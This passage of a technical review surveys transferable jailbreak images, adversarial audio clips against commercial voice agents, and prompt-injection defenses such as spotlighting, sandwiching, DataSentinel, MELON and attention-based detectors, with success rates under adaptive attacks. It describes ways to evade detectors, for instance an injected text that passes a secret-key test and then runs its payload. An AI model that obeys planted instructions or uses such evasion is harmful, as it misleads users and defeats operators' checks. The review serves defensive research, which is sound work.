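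The attack limits what the image can exploit. During optimization, the researchers randomly moved, turned and resized it on a blank background, much as Sadasivan and colleagues varied the acoustics for their noise attack. They also restricted extreme pixel values and penalized differences between neighboring pixels. The attacker minimizes

(average loss over requests and random changes to the image) + λ · (differences between neighboring pixels)

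where λ sets the importance of smoothness.

The attack also has a looser text target. Instead of requiring exact tokens, it averages the vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It then compares the result, μₜ, with a weighted mixture eₜ of the tokens still to come in the target answer. The loss is the average of

1 − cos(angle between μₜ and eₜ)

so the image gets credit for making the model begin in a different way with a similar meaning.

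On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rates were:

| Model | No attack | Added text, no image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (the surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | Not reported | 30.4% |

The middle column matters because the attack apparently also adds an instruction to each request to list steps and begin with a set phrase. On LLaVA, this added text accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. The image made a large difference on Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM, so the attack transferred, including to a different model family.

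The full attack succeeded on an average of 52.2% of AdvBench requests across the five models other than the surrogate, compared with 6.0% without an attack. On two other sets of requests, it raised the average success rate from 40.6% to 71.1% and from 35.1% to 58.5%. The high rates without an attack show that some of these models were already poorly protected.

The attack had a smaller effect on three commercial models. Its success rate rose from 26% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models from earlier generations, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. They also didn't report how well the added text worked on these models without the image.

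The attack needed the limits on the image to transfer well to other models. Without them, it still succeeded on 63.3% of AdvBench requests to the surrogate, but the average on four other models fell from 57.6% to 29.9%, little more than the added text achieved alone. Requiring exact tokens lowered the average from 57.6% to 40.2%. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that their images had too much freedom to exploit the peculiarities of each model.

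The random movements also produced shapes that resembled letters. Cui and colleagues argue that many models recognize such shapes because their training includes reading text in pictures. If so, the image may work partly because different connectors translate these shapes in similar ways. That would reconcile the result with the account based on private representations. But the researchers didn't measure how similar the models' representations were, so this explanation is a guess.

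### Sounds that carried over to commercial agents

Chen and colleagues tried their altered recordings on three commercial voice agents. One came from Microsoft and two from Mistral AI. For the Microsoft agent and the smaller Mistral one, they built the clips on public versions of the same models. The larger Mistral agent has the same audio encoder as the smaller one, but a language model with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. For each kind of misbehavior, the researchers sent 50 clips that had already worked on a local model:

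| Misbehavior | Microsoft, related public model | Mistral small, related public model | Mistral large, shared audio encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

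The average is about 75% for the Microsoft agent, 72% for the smaller Mistral agent and 45% for the larger one. An attacker who sent untested clips would succeed less often, although it is easy to test clips on a public model first. The tool attacks worked even though the researchers didn't know how the commercial agents presented their tools to the model. Success fell most for malicious links when the language model changed, probably because a link is useless if the model gets one character wrong.

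A shared audio encoder helped even less in *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak that adds one universal perturbation to spoken requests. *GRM* restricts the perturbation to frequency bands that contribute strongly to the jailbreak but little to the model's understanding of the words. Perturbations built separately for each of four audio-language models succeeded on 88.5% of new harmful requests on average, compared with 17.8% for unaltered speech.

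All four models use the same Whisper encoder, yet most perturbations worked less well on models they weren't built on. The most useful frequency bands also differed between models. The exception was a perturbation built on Qwen2.5-Omni, which succeeded 71.2% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2 and 70.2% on MERaLiON, compared with 26.0% and 6.7% for unaltered speech. Wang and colleagues think it may have transferred partly because it used all 128 frequency bands, while the others used 48. But the perturbation also made the two models transcribe ordinary speech much less accurately, getting 43% and 29% of words wrong, compared with 11% and 5% without it.

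It is therefore risky to judge whether two models are related from a single shared component. A perturbation optimized through a whole model can depend on how the language model responds to the encoder's output. One that targets only the encoder, like Ziv and colleagues', might transfer better between models that share that encoder.

### When secret weights help

Keeping weights secret helps most when no similar model is public. The attacker then has to rely on transfer between unrelated models, which is usually weaker and less predictable, especially for images and sounds that must produce an exact output. Even then the protection is partial, because UltraBreak made commercial models somewhat less safe without access to their weights. An attacker may also be able to use distillation to make a surrogate model more like the target. Angell and colleagues tested this only on open models, so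 it is uncertain how much distillation would help against a commercial service that limits or monitors queries.

Secrecy helps much less when a company builds a product on a public model, because an attacker can download the original and compute gradients for it. Ordinary further training often leaves the model's representations nearly unchanged, which may be why Schlarmann and Hein's images still worked on versions that other developers had trained further. The company should therefore test its product with attacks built on the original model.

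More extensive changes to a model may break some attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues' images lost most of their effect after the model was trained for two more passes through the data, and they never worked on the model with the separately trained connector. But nobody designed these changes as defenses, and attackers who optimized against eight closely related models together overcame most of the other changes. A developer would have to test any such change against an attacker who also optimizes against several variants of the model.

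Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that randomly rearranging a model's weights might prevent transfer. Their theorem implies that if the rearranged model still computes the same function, an adversarial picture, sound or text will still work on it, because every input produces the same output as before. Rearranging the weights could only stop an attacker who inserts numbers directly into the model's internal representations, which users of a commercial service normally can't do.

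## Can changing or hiding the context stop such an input?

A company that builds on a public model can't hide the model's weights, but it controls much of the context, which an attacker who plants an input in advance can't see. The company can use this advantage by adding warnings to the prompt, marking off untrusted text, or testing the model with a question the attacker has never seen. These defenses stop many ready-made attacks, but most are much less effective against an attacker who has prepared for them.

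### What the defender adds or hides

The simplest defense is to warn the model. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes a long warning that mentions possible malicious text and restates the task, and a short one that only tells the model not to carry out commands in the untrusted input. Some defenders add examples of normal and manipulated conversations. The defender doesn't have to keep any of this secret, and assumes only that the attacker hasn't built the input to work despite this particular wording.

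In sandwiching, the application repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so the attacker's instructions are no longer the last ones in the context. For an agent, the application does this after every piece of data that a tool returns (*RAISED*, 2026). The attacker usually doesn't know the task, so the defender hopes they can't write a payload that fits in with it.

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text. In a common version, the application puts fixed markers around each tool response, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who knew the markers could include a closing one in the planted text, so this defense assumes the attacker doesn't know them. Random markers make that assumption safer because the application generates them after the attacker has written the text. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) develops a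 defense of this kind that generates new markers as the application assembles the prompt.

Known-answer detection tests untrusted text before the main model receives it. The application asks a separate detection model to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*). If the key is missing from the answer, the detection model has probably followed instructions in the text, and the application rejects the text. DataSentinel is a version whose developers trained the detection model to be especially easy to hijack, so that the test catches hidden instructions more often. The attacker may know how the test works but supposedly can't know the key.

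MELON, another defense for agents, runs the agent once as usual and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool responses. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call was probably prompted by the tool responses, not the user. The defense relies on the attacker not knowing the substitute request.

### Why the wording may not matter

There is a simple argument that warnings, reminders and markers should do little against a universal input:

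1. The defender's wording is one more part of the context.
2. The input succeeds in most contexts of a population that includes this wording or resembles it.
3. Therefore the input will probably succeed in spite of the wording.

Warnings, examples, repeated tasks and markers are all tokens in the same sequence as the attack. An ordinary model has no mechanism that enforces their priority, although developers can train models to separate instructions from data. Other defenses alter the input itself. *PARSE* (2026), for instance, describes paraphrasing, in which a model rewrites the retrieved text before the agent uses it. A trigger full of broken code might not survive paraphrasing, even if it works in many contexts.

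A warning of ordinary length also does little to change how attention is divided. In the earlier example, 50 adversarial tokens that each counted as much as 20 ordinary ones received 67% of the attention, with 500 ordinary tokens receiving the rest. Adding a 60-token warning lowers that share to 64% if its tokens are ordinary too. To have a large effect, the warning would have to draw far more attention per token than ordinary text does, or change how the model treats the attacker's text.

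Chen and colleagues tested the second premise by adding a defensive prompt to Voxtral-Mini and giving it sound clips built for the undefended model. The prompt explained auditory prompt injection, gave one normal and one manipulated example, and told the model to ignore malicious instructions. The success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehavior, but it fell further for clips that made the model refuse a request or pass on a malicious link.

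The attacker had not prepared for this prompt, so the result is good evidence that a universal input can still work with wording its maker never considered. But the result comes from only one prompt and one small model. The prompt was also not very good, because its manipulated example showed an assistant giving in to an attack, and neither example showed one resisting.

When the second premise is false, the attacker can often make it true. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which describes Google DeepMind's tests of its own models, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker optimizes one trigger over a set of invented conversations. An attacker who knows that the target uses a certain warning can include it in those conversations. If the target uses random markers, the attacker can generate many and average over them, much as the loudspeaker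 attack averaged over random distortions.

Random markers therefore prevent the attacker from forging a closing marker, but otherwise only add variety to the contexts. That variety may still make the attack harder, since the same input now has to meet more conditions. A defense could do better if its wording were both secret and unlike anything in the attacker's sample, at least until the attacker learned enough to imitate it.

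It also matters who moves last. If S(x, c) is the success rate of input x under the defender's wording c, then

max over x of min over c of S(x, c) ≤ min over c of max over x of S(x, c)

The defender chooses the wording after seeing the input on the left side, while on the right side the attacker chooses the input after seeing the wording and can do at least as well. The right side is more realistic for a new attack, because attackers can usually study a product once it is on sale. The left side fits an image posted a year ago, because a company can rewrite its prompt today and the image can't change. How much rewriting the prompt helps depends on how many wordings the image already works with, and the clips of Chen and colleagues still worked fairly well with the new prompt.

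### When the attacker knows the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on adaptive attacks. It tested 12 defenses, of which three were prompts, two relied on secrets, and the rest were filters or trained models. The researchers chose attack methods to suit each defense. In one method, a language model kept rewriting the planted text in response to the agent's behavior. In another, a model learned to write attacks by trial and error. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rates for most of the defenses were originally reported as near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

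The clearest comparison uses AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and bookings. Each cell below gives the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack text, followed by that of the rewriting search, which could make up to 800 attempts per scenario:

| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Sandwiching | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% | 0%, 89% |
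| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% | 0%, 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% | 23%, 95% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% | 0%, 84% |

Spotlighting and sandwiching only slightly reduced the standard text's success rate on Gemini and Llama. Among models on which the standard text worked without a defense, the lowest success rate with either defense was 1%, on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. The text succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without either defense, so a very low success rate in a test like this can be due more to the model than to the prompt around the text.

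The partial exception is GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, where the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios instead of 75%. With about 80 scenarios, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not run one.

They noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defensive prompts and without them, as one would expect if the defensive wording were just another context. Many successful texts presented the payload as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't discredit that claim, and may give the model another reason to take the step.

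Optimizing the defensive wording didn't solve the problem either. RPO, one of the 12 defenses, uses gradients to find a prompt that prevents known jailbreaks. Attacks aimed at that prompt succeeded 98% of the time when the researchers trained a model to write them, and 96% when they used a gradient-based search.

In the contest, Spotlighting had no consistent effect. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. Each defense appeared in only one scenario, and participants didn't know which defenses they faced, so these differences may have little to do with Spotlighting. Participants did get past Spotlighting 265 times and sandwiching 178 times.

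None of this directly shows that a universal input would succeed. Nasr and colleagues optimized a separate text for each scenario, which had its own user task and payload, and counted the scenario as a success if any attempt worked. One text for all scenarios would probably do worse. Chen and colleagues made universal sound clips, but did not prepare them for the defense. A direct test would add several warnings to the conversations used to build a clip, then try the clip with warnings written by other people.

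### Newer tests, with smaller losses

A benchmark from November 2026 is kinder to the defensive prompts. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, converted three existing tests of agents into tests of prompt injection. (This is not the Wang group that built the *GRM* jailbreak.) AppWorld simulates everyday apps, VitaBench simulates customer service, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work. A language model rewrote each planted text in up to 12 rounds, and the researchers then ran the finished text in the original environment. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as both the agent and the attacker, the success rates were:

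| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 43.5% | 28.9% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |

Sandwiching roughly halved the success rate in all three environments, and Spotlighting did so in two.

Several differences may explain why the prompts helped here but hardly at all in the AgentDojo tests. The agents and tasks were different, the attacker here had far fewer attempts, and the two groups counted successes differently. A text that works one time in five may well succeed at least once in a long search, but it will usually fail when run once more. An attacker who posts a text on a web page gets one attempt per visitor, so the success rate of the finished text matters more for a universal input. But the attacker can also test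 many candidates beforehand and post the best.

The remaining 20% to 38% is far too much for an agent that can send money or delete files. Even without an attack, sandwiching also lowered the agent's score from 82.2% to 68.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 82.5% to 73.6% on AppWorld, and spotlighting lowered it by two to five points.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also separated payloads that add an action, such as sending somebody a password, from payloads that alter an action the user wanted anyway, such as changing the amount of a payment. On AppWorld, the payloads that alter an action succeeded more often. This may be another reason why reminders have a limited effect, because an agent can pay the wrong amount while still following a reminder to do the user's task.

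### A secret that the model can read

An input that works in every context can be easier to detect. Known-answer detection asks the model to repeat a secret key while it processes the suspect text, and flags the text if the key is missing from the output. A text that overrides every context will also override this request, so it will be flagged. To avoid detection, the text has to let the model repeat the key during the test and still take control of the real task.

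Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this. The attacker can't guess the key, since seven random letters allow 26⁷, or about eight billion, possibilities. But the detection model has to receive the key in the same prompt as the untrusted text, so the attacker can inject an instruction to answer any test correctly and carry out the payload only when there is no test.

Choudhary and colleagues express the chance that the detector misses an attack as

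P(missed) = ε₁ + ε₂ · I

Here ε₁ is the probability that the detection model follows the test question, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected instruction. I is 1 if following that instruction produces the key, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model follows the test question 10% of the time, the injected instruction 85% of the time and neither 5% of the time. The detector then misses 10% of ordinary attacks (I = 0) and 95% of adaptive ones (I = 1). If further training changes ε₁ to 1% and ε₂ to 98%, the detector misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 99% of adaptive ones. So the training that helps DataSentinel catch ordinary attacks also makes it more vulnerable to adaptive ones.

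In 500 trials with different random keys, an injected instruction made DataSentinel's detection model reveal the key 94.8% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues then wrote one attack template by hand and used it with seven kinds of payload task, including spam detection and grammar correction. DataSentinel detected about 1% to 13% of the attacks for six of these tasks and 53.5% for the seventh, writing a summary. When the payload was sentiment analysis, the attack both escaped detection and got the right answer from Claude Sonnet 4 in 88.8% of cases.

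The template was designed with the defense in mind, and it stayed fixed while the user's task, the payload and the main model changed. This is the best evidence here that an attack can be both universal and adaptive. The setting favored the attacker, though, because the planted text replaced all of the untrusted data instead of being a small part of it.

Choudhary and colleagues also compared DataSentinel with the model its developers started from. The original model missed 4.5% to 11.7% of the adaptive attacks, while DataSentinel missed 46.5% to 98.7%. They conclude that the extra training did not make the detector more robust. However, the original model also rejected 79% to 100% of harmless texts, and a detector that rejects nearly everything will miss few attacks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the training did harm, but the structural flaw doesn't depend on this comparison.

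The researchers argue that hiding the test question as well as the key wouldn't help the defender for long, because a test has an answer fixed in advance, while the answer to a real task depends on the data. An attacker could write an injected text that exploits this difference without knowing the exact question. The researchers did not test this claim. The attacker would presumably have to practice on many invented tests, which is the same averaging over contexts as before.

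Nasr and colleagues evaded DataSentinel in a different way. Their text redefined the task, so that a model asked whether a message was positive or negative instead classified it as spam or not spam. DataSentinel never detected the attack, and the model performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

### Comparing answers across contexts

A defender could also use variety directly, by running the same request in several contexts and comparing the answers. Suppose the application runs each request five times, with different system prompts and different surrounding text, and raises a flag unless all five runs produce the attacker's output. If the input succeeds with probability p in each context and the failures are independent, the chance of a flag is

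1 − p⁵

An input that succeeds 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% chance of failing at least once in five independent tries, while one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance. Comparing the five results would therefore stop almost every weak input but let through most uses of a strong one.

In practice the defender doesn't know what output the attacker wants and can only look for disagreement between runs. The weak input fails in all five contexts 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time, and the runs then agree on a normal answer, so nothing is flagged but no harm is done. In the other 83% of cases the runs disagree, except for the 0.2% in which all five attacks succeed.

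The assumption of independence is weak because all five runs share the same request, model and adversarial input. An input that works in one run will often work in the others. In the extreme case, an input with an average success rate of 30% works in every context for 30% of requests and in no context for the rest. All five runs then give the same result, so the attack succeeds unnoticed 30% of the time, instead of the 0.2% expected if the runs were independent. For an input with an average success rate of 90%, the figure rises from 59% to 90%.

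Less extreme cases lie in between. If the input succeeds with probability 0.9 per context on a third of requests and never on the rest, all five runs produce the attacker's output about 0.9⁵/3 ≈ 20% of the time. If the runs are independent once the request is fixed, the chance that all five succeed is the average of p⁵ over requests, where p is the input's success probability on a given request. That average is never smaller than the fifth power of the average p, so differences between requests can only help the attacker escape.

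Varying the contexts helps the defender more than adding similar ones. Suppose one of the five contexts reduces the strong input's success to 10%, while the other four leave it at 90%. The chance that all five succeed falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6%. The defender would need 26 contexts of the original kind to bring it that low. But an attacker who discovers the unusual context can add it to the sample.

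Extra runs also cost money and cause false alarms. If each run of a harmless request has a 2% chance of giving an answer odd enough to be flagged, five independent runs will flag almost 10% of harmless requests. Changing the context can legitimately change the answer, so using very different contexts would cause more false alarms.

Comparing five runs detects an input that stops working when the surrounding context changes, while MELON detects one that keeps working when the user's request is replaced. An input that produced the same tool call in every context would therefore evade the five-run comparison but be detected by MELON. However, universal inputs don't have to be always active, as shown by the images that took effect only with a particular question. To evade MELON, an attacker would need text that works with real requests but does nothing with the substitute one.

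On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defense, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the normal run. With a full description of the defense, it succeeded 95% of the time. Contest participants beat MELON 69 times but found it harder to beat than the defensive prompts. On five of the six models in that scenario, a smaller share of submissions succeeded with MELON than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

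### What these defenses still stop

Many attackers won't run a long search or study the defense, and existing defenses can stop simpler attacks. MELON reduced the success rate of the standard AgentDojo attack text from 30% to 0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, DataSentinel caught every example of an older handwritten attack and flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. *PARSE* describes Spotlighting as effective against injections with an obvious form, and Spotlighting adds almost no overhead.

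Plain warnings are less dependable. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), ready-made attacks still succeeded 99.5% of the time against a warning on one kind of task. As *BASIS* (2026) points out, a defensive prompt also gives no signal when it fails, so the operator needs a separate check on outputs or actions to detect the failure. A detector does give a signal, but if it rejects whole documents, one malicious sentence in a 50-page report would keep the user from getting any answer about the report.

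Datta and colleagues designed SONAR to avoid this by deleting only the suspicious sentences. A small model estimates whether each sentence in the untrusted text supports or contradicts the user's instruction. SONAR then removes the sentences that stand out, along with neighbors closely connected to them. It has held up better in adaptive tests than the other defenses here. Its developers tested it on 208 prompts by repeating the malicious instruction, scattering it among harmless sentences, and adding optimized text to disguise it. None of these attacks succeeded more than 2.4% of the time.

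SONAR's developers ran these tests themselves and warn that stronger attacks may exist. Their optimized text lowered only the measured contradiction with the user's instruction, but SONAR also checks how well the instruction supports each sentence and whether the sentence reads like a command. An attacker who optimized against all three checks might do better. SONAR was already weaker on programming tasks, where ready-made attacks succeeded 15% of the time. It also deletes at least one sentence from nearly every text, malicious or not, which lowered the main models' performance on clean inputs by 4.3 points on average.

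SONAR's better results are consistent with the argument about wording, because SONAR removes the adversarial text instead of surrounding it with more context. Even an input that works across thousands of contexts has no effect if the model never receives it. But SONAR depends on dividing the input into sentences and comparing their meanings, so it doesn't apply to an altered photograph or a faint echo in a recording.

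## Can a defender detect a reused input or train the model to resist it?

Even where SONAR doesn't apply, a defender can benefit from the attacker reusing an input. Suppose a service notices 1% of successful attacks, perhaps because users complain, and its chance of noticing each one is independent of the others. An input used successfully once then has a 99% chance of escaping notice, while one used successfully 300 times has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Once the service has a copy of the input, it can block it or train its next model to resist it. Different universal inputs may also have similar effects inside a model, and a detector could look for those effects even in inputs it hasn't seen before.

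### Matching known inputs

The simplest approach is to compare new files with a list of known adversarial inputs. An exact comparison is easy to defeat, since changing one sound sample by the smallest possible step produces a different file and probably leaves the attack intact. Approximate matching tolerates such edits, but if an attacker has altered a popular song so slightly that listeners hardly notice, a match loose enough to catch edited copies of the altered version may also block the original.

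A list is most useful against people who copy published attacks, and does little to stop an attacker who can build new ones. Chen and colleagues needed 32 minutes on two graphics processors to build an attack into a one-minute recording for Gemma-3n, the smallest of their 13 models. At that rate, the same two processors could produce 45 clips a day, each based on a different recording. A ten-minute recording took 107 minutes, and larger models would probably take longer too, but this is still little computing time for an attacker who expects to reach thousands of users. For text, a single search can yield several working suffixes, because its intermediate versions sometimes work as well.

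An attacker who adds one perturbation to many different photographs takes a greater risk. If a service averages enough of these photographs, they blur into a nearly uniform background, while the perturbation stays the same. For example, if a pixel typically varies by 60 steps between photographs, averaging 900 unrelated photographs reduces that variation to 60/√900 = 2 steps. A perturbation of 10 steps would then stand out clearly against the average of ordinary photographs, and the service could search for it in new uploads. But the service would first have to know which photographs to average, and the attacker could switch perturbations before it found out.

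### Detecting unusual attention

Successful adversarial sound clips draw the model's attention away from the user's request, and Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for this shift. For each attention head, they measured the answer tokens' attention to the recording and subtracted the same tokens' attention to the request. They reduced these differences to a few dimensions and trained a linear classifier on the result to separate normal recordings from adversarial ones.

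Of the recordings the detector flagged, 98% were adversarial (a precision of 0.98), and it flagged 93% of the adversarial recordings (a recall of 0.93). The precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were adversarial, the detector flagged about 1.9% of the normal ones. At that rate, among 10,000 recordings with a single adversarial one, it would raise about 190 false alarms and probably catch the attack, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but not if the alarm blocks the recording.

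The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and built new clips designed to draw a smaller share of the model's attention. The attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall fell to 0.69, so the chance of escaping detection rose from 7% to 31%.

This was a fairly mild test, because the attacker only lowered the attention target and didn't optimize against the detector itself. A stronger attacker would minimize

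(1/n) Σᵢ [ L(x, cᵢ) + λ · d(x, cᵢ) ]

where d(x, cᵢ) is the detector's score for input x in context cᵢ and λ sets the importance of avoiding detection. A universal input then has to do two things in most contexts, succeed and look normal, so this is a harder problem than the original one. How much harder depends on whether the attack needs the attention that gives it away.

*BASIS* tests an attacker of this stronger kind, though for text and without requiring one input to work everywhere. Its defense examines attention at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. If a head gives a share I of its attention to the developer's instructions and a share D to the untrusted data, the defense computes

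ρ = I / (I + D)

An injected instruction tends to shift some heads' attention toward the data. For example, if a head's attention changes from I = 0.3 and D = 0.1 to I = 0.1 and D = 0.3, ρ falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

A linear classifier using these ratios separated injected texts from clean ones perfectly in tests on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B it needed only about ten heads per task. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on each of six kinds of ready-made attack, and each one recognized the other five kinds perfectly. This is the best evidence here that different attacks leave a common trace inside a model, although none of these attacks was designed to hide that trace.

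The defense has a second classifier, which predicts whether the model will obey the injected instruction. Models ignore many injections, so a service that rejects every text containing one will often refuse a task the model would have performed correctly. In one test, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections with the plainest prompt and all 500 with the two most protective prompts. The defense rejects a text only when both classifiers flag it, and it refused between 0% and 12.4% of these ignored injections, depending on the prompt. At most 3.8% of all attacks got past the defense and succeeded.

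The adaptive attackers could see the classifiers' scores and optimized texts to take over the model while lowering one of the two scores. They ran four tests of 50 attacks each, all on one model, one task and one prompt. The most effective attack used GCG against the second classifier. It reduced the share of successful attacks that the defense caught from 94.0% to 73.3%, and raised the share of all attempts that got through and succeeded from 0.6% to 24.0%. With only 50 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the 24.0% figure is 14% to 37%.

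In the other three tests, including both that targeted the first classifier, no successful attack got through. With 50 attempts each, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Hiding an injection's presence was apparently harder than hiding its effect. Using only the first classifier would probably have stopped more of the adaptive attacks, but the service would then reject every text that classifier flagged, including those with injections the model would have ignored.

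Both attention detectors require access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open-weight model can use these detectors itself, but one that rents a model through an ordinary commercial interface depends on the provider to run them.

### Masking part of the input

Another way to detect an adversarial input is to hide parts of it and check how the answer changes. The attack may stop working when a piece is missing because the attacker tuned the input carefully, while an ordinary recording or text usually keeps its meaning.

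Chen and colleagues tried this by masking some of the audio tokens and comparing the model's output probabilities before and after. If token i has probability pᵢ with the full recording and qᵢ with the masked one, the score is

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With only two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 85% and 15% gives a score of 0.02, while changing them to 50% and 50% gives 0.88.

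They measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The masking test reached 0.71 to 0.85, and it worked better when they masked less of the recording. At the threshold where the detector missed attacks and flagged normal recordings at the same rate, that rate was between 21% and 36%, far too high for routine use. The researchers suggest that the adversarial recordings make the model so confident that masking has little effect.

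Distorting the sound was even less useful. Chen and colleagues adapted WaveGuard, a method that compares a speech recognizer's transcripts of a recording before and after filtering, resampling or otherwise distorting it. None of the four distortions reached an AUC of 0.6. The adversarial changes in these clips resemble a room's echo, which these distortions probably don't remove. An attacker could also prepare for masking or distortion by averaging over masked and distorted versions during optimization, as the loudspeaker attack did with acoustic distortions, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

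Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, applied masking to text. Their detector makes many copies of a prompt, masks a few random words in each and measures how far the model's output scores shift from those for the full prompt. It then computes how unusual the largest shift is:

z = (largest shift − average shift) / (standard deviation of the shifts)

The idea is that a masked copy will stand out if it lacks the word that activates the attack. For a 100-word prompt, the default settings produce 200 copies with about four masked words each, so the chance that a particular word is never masked is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.03%.

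In tests of prompt injection and jailbreaks on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.90. On a separate set of jailbreaks written by people, it was 0.96 or higher. These tests included only successful attacks, because the detector has nothing to find when the model ignores an injection. In three of the five collections used for the first tests, every injection was the same handwritten sentence, so a list of known inputs would have caught them all.

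The largest shift stands out only if the other copies behave differently. Suppose masking either breaks an attack completely, causing a shift of 1, or has no effect. If a fraction f of the copies break the attack, then

z = √((1 − f) / f)

A one-word trigger is missing from 4% of the copies, which gives z = √24 ≈ 4.9. Suppose instead that the prompt ends with a 20-word optimized trigger and that masking any of its words breaks the attack. About 60% of the copies then break it, and z is only 0.8. A fragile attack could therefore look less suspicious than a harmless prompt, whose largest random shift might easily be two or three standard deviations above the average. A trigger so redundant that no masked copy breaks it would produce no shift to detect. Real shifts aren't all or nothing, but the calculation suggests that a detector that catches one-word triggers may miss long optimized ones.

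Lin and colleagues also tested harmful requests that another model had reworded to make them less obvious. UniGuardian's AUC fell to 0.67, compared with 0.81 for a simple method that asks a language model whether a prompt is acceptable. The simple method did well because the reworded requests still mentioned things like bombs. The rewording model hadn't been trained to lower UniGuardian's score, so an attacker who trained one to do so might reduce the AUC further. UniGuardian also needs the model's output scores, and the extra copies take a lot of computation. Even when the researchers ran detection and text generation together to save time, checking a prompt on a 70-billion-parameter model took 8 to 15 seconds on average.

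### Damping the strongest attention

A defender may be able to weaken an attack without recognizing it. GCG suffixes act mainly through the template tokens just before the answer, and Ben-Tov and colleagues used this to design a defense that treats every prompt the same way. Of all the contributions that the user's words make to these tokens, across every layer and attention head, the defense multiplies the 1% with the largest attention weights by 0.1.

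The researchers tested the defense on 1,500 GCG prompts for each of three models. They had chosen the prompts so that 60% succeeded without it:

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Change in quality of answers | Change in knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

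The quality measure is the share of harmless requests for which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's. These losses are small, and unlike a detector, the defense doesn't refuse anyone because of a false alarm.

More universal suffixes also tended to have larger attention weights among their top 1%, so the property that makes a suffix work on many requests may expose it to this defense. However, every suffix in the test predated the defense, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report no adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the defense could look for a suffix that spreads its influence over many medium-sized contributions. It is not known whether such a suffix could be as universal. Finding out would help show how much universality depends on a few strong attention links.

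The test also covered only jailbreak suffixes in short requests. When a model summarizes a long document, some of the strongest contributions probably come from words the summary depends on, so damping them might do more harm than it did in the test.

### Training against one shared perturbation

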